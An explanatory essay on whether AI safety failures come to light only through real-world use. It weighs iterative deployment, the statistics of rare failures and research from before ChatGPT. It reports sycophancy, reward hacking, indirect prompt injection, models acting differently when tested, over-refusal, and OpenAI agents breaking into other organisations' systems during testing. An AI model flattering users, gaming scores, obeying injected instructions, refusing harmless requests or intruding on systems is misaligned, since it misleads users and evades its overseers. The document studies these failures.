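# Safety Problems in AI That Came to Light Through Real-World Use

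## How a safety problem comes to light

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) find some faults before anyone outside the company has used their systems, and others only afterwards. Which faults are found at which stage has become part of a debate about how AI companies should work. Several companies practise iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and using what they learn from each step to make the next one safer. Defenders argue that real use exposes failures that research would miss. Critics reply that researchers had described many of these failures well before the public encountered them.

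Here, deployment means the use of a model for real tasks, whether by the developer's own staff or by the public. Public release means deployment to people outside the developer. The terms are separate because a company can learn a good deal from its staff's use of a model without releasing it.

Six problems serve as test cases for the argument:

- Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests, and an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made it notorious in April 2025.
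- Lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that do not exist, a costly form of hallucination, which is a false statement or invented source that a model presents as fact.
- In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in a page, email or file, and a model that reads them obeys as if the user had given them.
- Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that harms the person or that the person cannot easily give up.
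- Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.
- Coding agents, which are models that write and run software over many steps, sometimes turn to reward hacking: they get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

### How developers build and check a chat model

A chat model starts out as a program that continues text. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts them well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but has no settled way of answering a question.

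OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains its models. It first trains the base model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. OpenAI wrote that the choice and weighting of signals shape the model's final behaviour, and that each signal has its quirks.

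A score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. A false answer can still please a rater, and a program can pass its tests without doing its job. Sycophancy and reward hacking both arise from this mismatch.

Developers then connect the model to other software, such as web search, file access and filters, to form a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains several models, including GPT-5. Some failures occur only in the full system. A model that cannot open emails cannot obey an instruction hidden in one, so testing the model alone would not reveal that failure.

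OpenAI's 2025 account describes the checks the company runs before the full release of a model. It starts with test sets, fixed collections of prompts that measure things like mathematics, coding and chat performance. Experienced staff also talk with the candidate model at length to see whether anything feels wrong. Safety evaluations cover dangerous requests and delicate subjects such as suicide. For its most capable models, or for risky new features, the company adds red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. The last check is an A/B test, which is already a small public release. Some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares how the two groups rate and use the model.

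Some of these checks had more power to stop a launch than others. OpenAI's safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release. A developer can therefore measure a problem and still release the model.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, lists three weaknesses of the tests: they cover too few kinds of use, their prompts are unlike ordinary ones because someone picked them to provoke failures, and models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and behave differently. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teaming can find an extreme failure but doesn't show how often it would occur, because the testers deliberately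 avoid ordinary prompts.

In 2022, the AI developers OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs acknowledged that in some cases no amount of prevention removes all unintended harm. Their joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models*, therefore recommended documenting known weaknesses.

### Four stages and three readings

A safety problem usually passes through four stages: someone describes it, someone demonstrates it in a working system, someone measures how often it happens or how bad it is, and developers act on it. Different people often do the work at each stage, and the order can vary. For example, a company under pressure may act before anyone has measured the problem well.

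A problem meets the first stage when someone has described it specifically enough that a tester could have built a test from the description. Without this standard, almost anything would count, including a general worry that chatbots might mislead people.

The statement that a problem "surfaced only through use" can mean at least three things. It can mean that nobody had thought of the problem until users ran into it. It can mean that researchers knew of the problem from theory or laboratory models, but nobody had yet seen it in a deployed system. Or it can mean that people had already seen it in deployed systems, but developers gave it no priority until customers, journalists or judges made it hard to ignore.

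The case for public release is much stronger on some of these readings than on others. Where nobody had thought of the problem, people discovered it through use, and the remaining question is whether the company's own staff would have discovered it by using the system themselves. Where the problem was known only in theory or from the laboratory, use demonstrated it under real conditions, and the question is how hard it would have been to stage a convincing demonstration in-house. Where developers had simply not made the problem a priority, release put pressure on them to address it, but a company could have had the same benefit by acting on research it had already read.

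Each of the six cases needs checking against all three readings, because the readings are easy to confuse. A problem can surprise a product team even if academic papers described it long before. If users met a failure in March and a laboratory reproduced it in June, the laboratory might still have been able to find it without them. Perhaps it had no reason to look before March.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

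There is one argument for learning from use that needs no history at all, only probability. Suppose a model fails in some particular way with probability *p* on each use, and that the uses are independent. The chance of one use without the failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* uses in a row without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. So the chance of seeing the failure at least once in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

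If a model has a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has only about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of seeing it. If a million people then use the unchanged model once each, about 100 of them will encounter the failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests | Chance that it occurs among a million users | Expected failures among a million users |
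|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | almost 100% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 1 |

In the bottom row, failures average one per million uses, but some millions will contain two or three failures and others none, so a failure is not certain in any given million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in a footnote and treats the probability of a failure as equal to the average number of failures, which is a fair approximation only when *n* times *p* is well below 1.

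The same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test shows no failures. Setting the chance of no failures in *n* trials, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, the surgeons Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to other surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and said it works well for more than 30 cases.

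A system that passes a thousand tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a million users with one conversation each would see 3,000 failures. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

Engineers of self-driving cars faced the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

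For chat models the gap is even wider. Jones, Tong and colleagues observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Randomness widens the gap further, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so a test that asks only once can miss harmful answers. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when the researchers took only its single most likely response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

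Statistical methods can help testers estimate the risk of rare bad behaviour before a model is released. Jones and colleagues score each test query by how likely it is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it hasn't yet done so, and extrapolate from the highest scores. In 86% of their forecasts about misuse, they used 900 queries to predict the worst risk among 90,000 to within a factor of ten. Angell and colleagues steer a model towards harmful answers and then correct for the steering, which cuts the number of samples they need by a factor of 10 to 20. Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model also helps, but in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

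But the arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use, and this is where I would expect most of the damage to be done.

 

According to Jones and colleagues, a test can miss a failure because it has too few queries or because they are the wrong kind. Adding more queries of the same kind fixes only the first problem. If a test set contains no long, distressed, late-night conversations, even a million clean results from it don't show how the model behaves in one. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts, which are too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The statistical methods of Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues also require a definition of the behaviour, so they can help measure it but can't identify behaviour that nobody has described. Replay is less limited in this respect, because developers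 can search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed, as Williams and colleagues did.

Rarity does not explain every missed failure, either. A failure that occurs in one conversation in fifty would appear about twenty times in a thousand suitable tests. If a failure that common reaches the public unnoticed, the more likely explanation is that nobody ran the right test or nobody with authority cared about the result.

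### The problems that stay hidden

All six cases are problems that surfaced, so nobody can infer from them how many others remain hidden in models that millions of people use every day. The cases also leave out faults that developers find and fix before release, since these seldom make the news. A list of famous failures therefore tends to make real-world use look better at detecting problems than it is, and pre-release testing look worse.

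Some failures also surface more readily than others. An opposing lawyer has good reason to look up a court case that an AI invented, but someone who receives a flattering answer is unlikely to complain about it. The 3/*n* rule assumes that someone would notice a failure if it occurred, and in ordinary use nobody checks most conversations for failures. Public complaints don't give a failure rate either, because they don't show how many times people used the system.

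Developers have the better records. OpenAI has acknowledged on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally cannot see real conversations, which are private, and that often only the laboratory that built the model has the most informative evidence. A company may have known of a problem for months before the first public report, in which case readers of the public record would credit the wrong people with finding it.

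## The case that real use reveals what research misses

OpenAI has defended releasing AI systems to learn from their use since at least March 2022, and its reasons have grown more ambitious. The 2022 statement, which contains most of the evidence, concerned misuse the company had encountered among its customers. In April 2023 OpenAI made the broader claim that there is a limit to what a laboratory can find out, and in March 2025 it made the idea part of its view of how AI progresses.

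### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3's customers

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says that real use gave the company insights it could not have gained otherwise. In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language model GPT-3 through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model running on OpenAI's computers. The company could therefore monitor use and act against customers who broke its rules. Access began with a small private group, and OpenAI removed the waiting list shortly before publishing the paper.

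OpenAI had prepared for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The company had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018 and had worked with outside experts on trial demonstrations. It designed its usage rules and detection tools mainly to address the risks this research had led it to expect, such as misleading political text from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a model that writes code.

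In its first risk assessments, OpenAI gave more prominence to influence operations than to spam or racist role-play. It then detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including generating spam to promote dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

OpenAI capped the length of the text that GPT-3 could generate because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. It then found in a pilot study of longer outputs that the caps had little effect on policy violations. Its staff came to think that short posts that amplify misleading material or draw attention to it could be the greater risk. This is the best evidence in the 2022 account, because experience contradicted a prediction that OpenAI had acted on. But OpenAI published no figures for the effect, and the pilot seems to have involved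 only a small number of customers, so a developer might have learned the same thing without a wide release.

OpenAI had found academic test sets of limited help for several reasons. Some measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while others lumped very different harms together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, which don't show what a model writes when it answers freely. The prompts often differed in style from those of real customers. The test sets also left out things that mattered in practice, such as whether the model followed a safety restriction in its instructions, or whether it produced erotic content, which OpenAI had found correlated with misuse.

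A laboratory could fix several of these defects without releasing anything, for example by replacing a multiple-choice question with an open one. But OpenAI could find the link between erotic content and misuse only in records of what people did. The company used such lessons to develop new measures of toxicity and to build classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as hate speech or violence. It then used the classifiers to filter its training data.

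OpenAI's wording covers both misuse it had not anticipated and misuse it had anticipated but not expected to be so common, and it gave no count for either. By 2020, email users had been deleting advertisements for dubious pills for many years, so it is hard to believe that nobody could have thought of medical spam. More plausibly, OpenAI failed to foresee how much of it there would be. That is still a useful lesson for a safety team deciding which detector to build first.

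### From misuse to a theory of progress

In April 2023, when ChatGPT was already in public use, OpenAI stated the claim more broadly in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). It wrote that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because testing could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. The company therefore planned to release new systems to a steadily growing group, with safeguards, and improve them along the way. It meant this to supplement testing. OpenAI had worked on GPT-4 for more than six months between the end of training and release, and more than 70 outside experts later helped assess the risks of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI (2024).

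The 2023 statement also gave an example of use helping developers fix a fault. ChatGPT users flagged answers as incorrect, and OpenAI made those flags a main source of data for improving factual accuracy. It reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, but that figure doesn't show how much the flags contributed, since GPT-4 was also a more capable model.

OpenAI's second reason for gradual release was that society needs time to adjust to AI. It would hold even if developers learned nothing about their models' faults, so this argument should be considered separately from the claim that real use reveals faults that research misses.

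Learning from today's model helps with tomorrow's only if the two are sufficiently alike. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) addresses this point. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, to arrive in a sudden jump. If so, developers could practice for it only by treating weak systems with unusual caution. OpenAI gave this as its reason for initially refusing to release GPT-2, but its former policy lead disputed that account in Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025). OpenAI now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and it argued that, in that case, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

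The argument depends on how much each release differs from the last. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's new systems would differ so little from its old ones. OpenAI itself called insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. It also acknowledged that some models might carry unacceptable risks. It said it might test such models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

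In 2026 the company added another reason, which fits poorly with the one from 2025. OpenAI predicted in *Our principles* that the emergent behaviour of AI, meaning behaviour that nobody deliberately built in, will become harder to predict, and it presented iterative deployment as part of its response. Unpredictability gives a developer a reason to see how people use each new model, but it also makes experience with the current model a poorer guide to the next one.

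OpenAI has since asked for more checks before release without giving up the claim. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run (training that uses reward signals) on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories show they have enough safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

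Twelve days before that proposal, Altman told a conference that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the *New York Times*. One of the lessons he cited was an episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. This happened during testing, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Although the episode is a good example of learning from experience, it is a poor argument for public release because it didn't require the public to use the model.

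### Support from outside OpenAI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a related argument in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). It held that safety research needs close contact with the thing it studies, because people who only theorise can fix on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. It cited the history of machine learning, where researchers long assumed on theoretical grounds that neural networks might fail to learn because they would get stuck in local minima, poor solutions that no small adjustment improves. Meanwhile, the field was surprised by adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool a network.

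Anthropic also argued that the contact must be with frontier models. Large models differ in kind from small ones, and some changes come suddenly as models grow. The most serious dangers may arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and Anthropic expected that compelling evidence that large models are very dangerous could come only from studying them.

Anthropic's argument supports work on real models over pure theory. A company could accept all of it and release nothing, though it would have to pay for its frontier models in some other way. Anthropic wrote that its evidence came mostly from computational experiments, meaning the training and evaluation of models. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public.

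*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the AI Futures Notes blog, defends public release itself. The blog seems to belong to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The post warns that a company may use a powerful unreleased model to build an even more powerful one while the rest of society has little idea of what such models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had raised a similar concern in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Delaying release widens the gap between what the company has and what the public has seen, so the post supports a delay only if the company also slows development and internal use.

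The author thinks full public release is valuable for understanding what models can do, and guesses that giving access only to a few chosen partners loses most of the benefits. The author acknowledges that release could help people make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, but thought the risk of catastrophe from models of that time was quite low. Release also lets competitors use the model to speed up their own AI research, which the author considers perhaps the biggest drawback. Most of the argument is about who holds power and how well society can keep up. The post doesn't list any faults that release brought to light, so it adds less to the claim about discovery than its title might suggest.

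### The premises of the argument

These sources together support an argument with three premises:

1. How a model fails depends on how people use it.
2. Nobody can list those uses in advance.
3. Developers fix the failures that they can see.

If all three are true, public release leads developers to fix failures that they would otherwise have missed.

Few people would dispute the first. The same GPT-3 that wrote honest advertising copy for one customer could write medical spam for another.

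The third is only partly true. Seeing a problem did not always lead to a quick fix. OpenAI admitted that it took longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. Developers also have to be able to see the failure. They can monitor use through an API, but if they publish a model's weights, other people can run it on their own machines, where the developer sees very little. OpenAI wrote that its lessons applied mostly to companies that deploy models through an API.

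The argument depends most on its second premise, that developers cannot list every use in advance. If they could, they could test every use before release, and they would learn little from what happened afterward. The philosopher Seth Lazar supports this premise in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, where he describes the unpredictable ways people repurpose new technologies.

People who claim that real use reveals what research misses could mean either of two things, and different evidence would refute each. The first is that nobody would think of certain uses before release. To refute this for a given failure, a critic would need a testable description of the failure from before the release. If most of the serious failures have such a description, the claim is false as a general rule.

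Defenders could also be making a more modest claim, that researchers can imagine many misuses but cannot tell which will be common or harmful. The GPT-3 evidence fits this claim better. Old papers alone cannot refute it, because a developer with a hundred correct warnings still may not know which ten to deal with first. To test the claim fairly, researchers could write down before a launch which misuses they expect and how common each will be, and the company could compare the list with its records six months later. Accurate forecasts would count heavily against even this modest claim. Replaying past conversations comes close to such a test, but the uses it covers come from people who already had a released model.

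Even if all three premises hold, they don't show how many people need to use a model before its failures appear. A few hundred employees or trusted customers might be enough for some failures, and OpenAI's July 2026 report on a long-running model is relevant to that possibility. The premises also leave out the harm that users suffer before the developer fixes anything. Altman has said that people must accept "some bad things" in return for wide access to AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*). Whether the lessons justify the harm is a separate judgement, and the people harmed are often not the ones who decide.

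### Witnesses who profit from release

OpenAI and Anthropic both earn money by releasing models. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* pointed out that learning from hands-on experience suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. A company that wants to sell a product early has an obvious motive to believe that doing so is also the safe course.

The fairest reply separates what OpenAI saw from what it inferred. OpenAI was in a good position to know what its customers had done, and parts of its 2022 account were unflattering. Besides the failed length caps, it admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it saw the model as an internal research project. It also wrote that its internal studies of social impact often raised more questions than they answered. These admissions make the factual part of the account more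 believable, although OpenAI still chose which incidents to describe.

OpenAI's account is much weaker evidence of what it would have learned without release, because it never tried the alternative. One of its own examples even suggests that researchers can find valuable improvements without customers having to ask for them first. OpenAI developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, originally to make progress on long-term safety problems rather than for commercial reasons. Customers then overwhelmingly preferred it to the original GPT-3.

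Some people who don't sell models agree with part of the claim. CFG, a European think tank, wants regulation to begin before deployment, but its *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* accepts that some failures may become apparent only in real use. It cites the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users, and the fact that people got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite thorough testing. AI Futures Notes also supports part of the claim, and its author has no evident commercial interest in release. This support makes it harder to dismiss the claim as a sales pitch, but neither CFG nor the AI Futures Notes author had access to OpenAI's records to check it.

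Outsiders may soon be better placed to test the second premise. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would begin assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If such assessors could compare what OpenAI's staff expected before a launch with what users then did, they could test the premise directly. For failures that have already happened, the best available check is the public record of who described each one and when.

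## The case that research had already found these problems

Critics of iterative deployment can argue that researchers had described, and often demonstrated, most of the famous failures before products made them well known. For example, researchers had predicted sycophancy well before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and the theory of reward hacking is older than coding agents. If the critics are right, users suffered from problems that companies could have read about but overlooked.

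The companies could have learned of these problems from their own researchers. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks, and most of the team worked at the AI developer DeepMind. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a research programme for machine learning (ML) safety, and John Schulman of OpenAI was one of its four authors.

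Hendrycks and colleagues also gave a reason to act on such lists early. They cited a report on aircraft for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Engineers who leave safety until later have to work around earlier design choices. For example, the internet's designers built it as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made it secure. The 75% figure may not apply to chat models, though, since a developer can adjust a model after release far more easily than a manufacturer can redesign a wing.

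### Critics who accept part of the claim

Two prominent critics of OpenAI's March 2025 statement on safety make parts of this argument, but neither says that research had already found the problems. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, raised an objection concerning GPT-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered the statement at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*.

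Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, with precautions. He thinks OpenAI releases models mainly for business reasons, and that the safety argument happens to support the same choice. But he argues that because AI is improving exponentially, a company that waits to observe harm before taking precautions will take them too late. He also expects that some safety methods could suddenly stop working as models improve, in which case good results with the last model would be misleading. In his view, releasing models in steps is a good policy only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop.

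*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes two critics who came closer to the full argument. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, called the statement an excuse for releasing products without first testing them properly in isolation. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, accused OpenAI of "reckless experimenting on the public". The argument depends on examples of failures that researchers had described in advance, and neither critic, as quoted, named one.

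Critics can accept OpenAI's point that theory alone cannot predict every problem. They disagree with OpenAI about how much a laboratory can learn by experimenting on models it has not released.

Critics can more easily accept the more modest claim that only release shows which known problems matter and how much. They could still object to a wide release, because a small trial might be enough to rank those problems by importance.

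### The dispute over GPT-2

With GPT-2, OpenAI did act on a warning before public use had shown any harm. In February 2019, it announced the model but withheld the full version. Its stated reason, quoted by The Decoder, was that people might use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

The company then released GPT-2 in stages. It published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million about three months later. The full model had 1,558 million. The process took nine months, according to *Staged release*, a forum post about the practice. At the time, "staged release" meant publishing a weaker version first and using the interval to look for problems, but people have since used the term more loosely.

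Much of what OpenAI learned in the interval came from experiments. After six months, OpenAI reported a study by researchers at Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI's own research suggested that software could identify machine-written text with an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, while a useful detector would need at least 99.9%. The company also planned to watch how people used the 774-million-parameter version before it released the full model.

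Brundage, who had been closely involved in the release, rejected OpenAI's 2025 explanation that its "outsized caution" came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He saw the staged release as an early example of iterative deployment, in which the company shared lessons at each step. OpenAI's six-month account from 2019 supports him, since it covers disinformation, detection and coordination with other laboratories but does not mention AGI.

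Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI was setting a standard under which concerns counted as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He does not oppose learning from use, and is the first-listed author of OpenAI's 2022 account of GPT-3's customers. But a company that applied the standard he feared could hardly ever act on a problem described in a research paper, and would have to wait until the harm occurred.

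### Two lists from before ChatGPT

The two 2021 papers can be used to test how much researchers had foreseen, because they predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Weidinger and colleagues sorted 21 risks into six areas and illustrated most of them with invented dialogues. Hendrycks and colleagues described a dozen research problems under four headings. In the table, "clear" means that someone could have built a test for the problem from the description.

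| Problem | Weidinger and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Vague: agreeing with a user's stereotypes | Vague: gaming human approval |
| Invented legal citations | Clear on false legal advice and invented sources | Clear on fabrication, with nothing about courts |
| Indirect prompt injection | Absent | Absent |
| Emotional dependence | Vague: misplaced trust and excessive use | Vague: spending most of one's time with chatbots |
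| Over-refusal | Clear, but only for topics linked to hate speech | Absent |
| Reward hacking | Absent | Clear, under the name "proxy gaming" |

Three of the six problems are clearly described in at least one of the papers. Weidinger and colleagues warned that false legal advice could lead someone to break the law or lose money. In another of their dialogues, a chatbot recommends "physical escalation" to a quarrelling couple and cites an invented study, with an author, year and percentage, in support. They didn't connect the two and describe a lawyer citing an invented case, but a tester who had asked a model for legal advice with sources and checked them would have had a good chance of finding the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote more generally that language models gave fluent explanations that were "entirely fabricated".

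Weidinger and colleagues came close to writing a test for over-refusal when they described a chatbot that avoids topics associated with hate speech, and so gives no completion for "the Holocaust was" but does give one for "the Cultural Revolution was". For reward hacking, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of an AI in a boat-racing game that got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats, without finishing the race.

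The vague entries would have helped a tester much less. Weidinger and colleagues mentioned the "yea-sayer" effect, in which a chatbot agrees with a user's harmful stereotype, but their concern was the stereotype, not flattery. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a model trained to win human approval might learn to deceive people. That is close to the mechanism behind sycophancy, but a tester who read the warning would probably have looked for lies rather than excessive praise.

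On emotional dependence, Weidinger and colleagues imagined an anxious user asking a chatbot for therapy or friendship, but they worried mainly that the user would trust it too much. They mentioned addictive applications in passing. Hendrycks and colleagues asked how people should act if many humans spend most of their time with "compelling bots", and left the question to philosophical analysis.

Both teams missed indirect prompt injection. Hendrycks and colleagues came closest, warning that attackers could post poisoned text online to plant a hidden trigger in models later trained on it. That attack changes a model during training, whereas indirect prompt injection affects a finished model when it reads the injected instruction. Weidinger and colleagues had excluded risks that depend on specific applications, which ruled out many of the failures of a model connected to someone's email. Two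 papers are a small sample, and someone else may have described the attack by then.

The papers also drew more on public use than their dates suggest. Weidinger and colleagues worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, when GPT-3 already had customers, and they relied partly on news reports. They classed 11 risks as "observed" and 10 as "anticipated". Their clear descriptions of false legal advice and over-refusal come under observed risks, while emotional dependence comes under anticipated ones. One of their examples is the chatbot Lee Luda, which had disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Some of the findings cited from the paper as proof that research came first may therefore have come from earlier users.

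### The hindsight objection

Defenders of release can reply that this kind of test favours the forecasters. Someone who starts with six famous failures and searches old papers for warnings of them will miss the warnings that did not come true. The search measures recall, the share of real failures that researchers had predicted. A developer deciding what to work on also needs to know the forecasts' precision, the share of predicted failures that turn out to matter, which the table does not measure.

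Hindsight also makes vague sentences seem more specific than they were. The remark about "compelling bots" looks like a warning about emotional dependence to a reader who knows what happened next, but readers in 2021 could just as easily have taken it as a question about the future of leisure.

At least four prominent expectations from before ChatGPT proved wrong. OpenAI feared malicious use of GPT-2, but Mowshowitz describes the impact as "nothing". OpenAI also misjudged the range of misuse of GPT-3 and the danger of long texts. Both 2021 teams reported that larger models repeated more falsehoods. A reader who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to be less truthful than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI reported that it was more truthful.

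Not all of these forecasts were bad. A precaution against an unlikely harm can be sensible even if the harm never comes, and Mowshowitz argues that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew at the time what the effect would be. OpenAI had published the model's weights and could not monitor what most people did with them, so "nothing" can only mean nothing that anyone noticed. OpenAI correctly predicted that people would misuse GPT-3 but misjudged which misuse deserved the most preparation.

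A list of dozens of risks does not help much with that kind of error. To decide what to fix first, a developer needs to know how often each failure will happen, how much harm it will do and how much a fix will cost. Weidinger and colleagues did not rank their risks, and they wrote that the likelihood of all ten anticipated risks needed further analysis. Benchmarks existed for only some of the areas they covered. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged on their first page that it was often unclear which safety problems to prioritise. A team that had time for five of the 21 risks and picked them at random would have had only a 24% chance of including false legal advice.

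Developers also could not simply address the listed risks one by one, because a fix for one can make another worse. Weidinger and colleagues noted, for example, that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups.

But the objection is a better excuse for not fixing a problem than for not looking for it. Rough tests for most of the twenty-one risks would cost a company little compared with training a frontier model. A false alarm would waste only some staff time. The company needs to rank the risks when fixes are expensive or make the product worse for users.

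### Four questions that divide the two sides

The two sides part on four questions, and the answers can differ even within a single case:

1. Was the problem known?
2. Could researchers have shown it without a product?
3. Could they have measured it without many users?
4. Would anyone have acted?

If a problem was clearly described before the release, the critics are right that it was already known. A vague description should count for very little, because it is easy to read more into it in hindsight.

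Some failures can be demonstrated without a product. The boat race, for example, took place in a game. Weidinger and colleagues also describe how medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and it answered that it thought so. When a failure appears only during real work, use by a company's own staff may be enough to expose it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing tests had not captured.

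The extent of these problems is harder to measure before a public launch. The Cornell study could show how convincing GPT-2's articles were, but not how many people would use the model to deceive others. Weidinger and colleagues noted that there was little research on how people interact with powerful chatbots, partly because researchers in that field could seldom get access to one. A developer could have given them access without a public launch, but they still would not have learned how common each use would be among millions of people.

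The hardest question to answer from published papers is whether anyone would have acted on the research. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that competition could push AI companies into shortcuts on safety, as it had with Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, said when he left in 2024 that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Sources told Fortune that OpenAI never gave that team the 20% of computing power it had promised. OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 shows that a developer can act before it is publicly embarrassed, though the company later called that caution excessive.

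## Sycophancy: was the GPT-4o failure of April 2025 predicted?

Sycophancy is a good first case because there is plenty of evidence on both sides. OpenAI published a detailed account of how it came to release a sycophantic model in April 2025, and by then researchers had been writing about the problem for more than three years.

### The update and the rollback

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o gave ChatGPT its default personality, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began rolling out an updated GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

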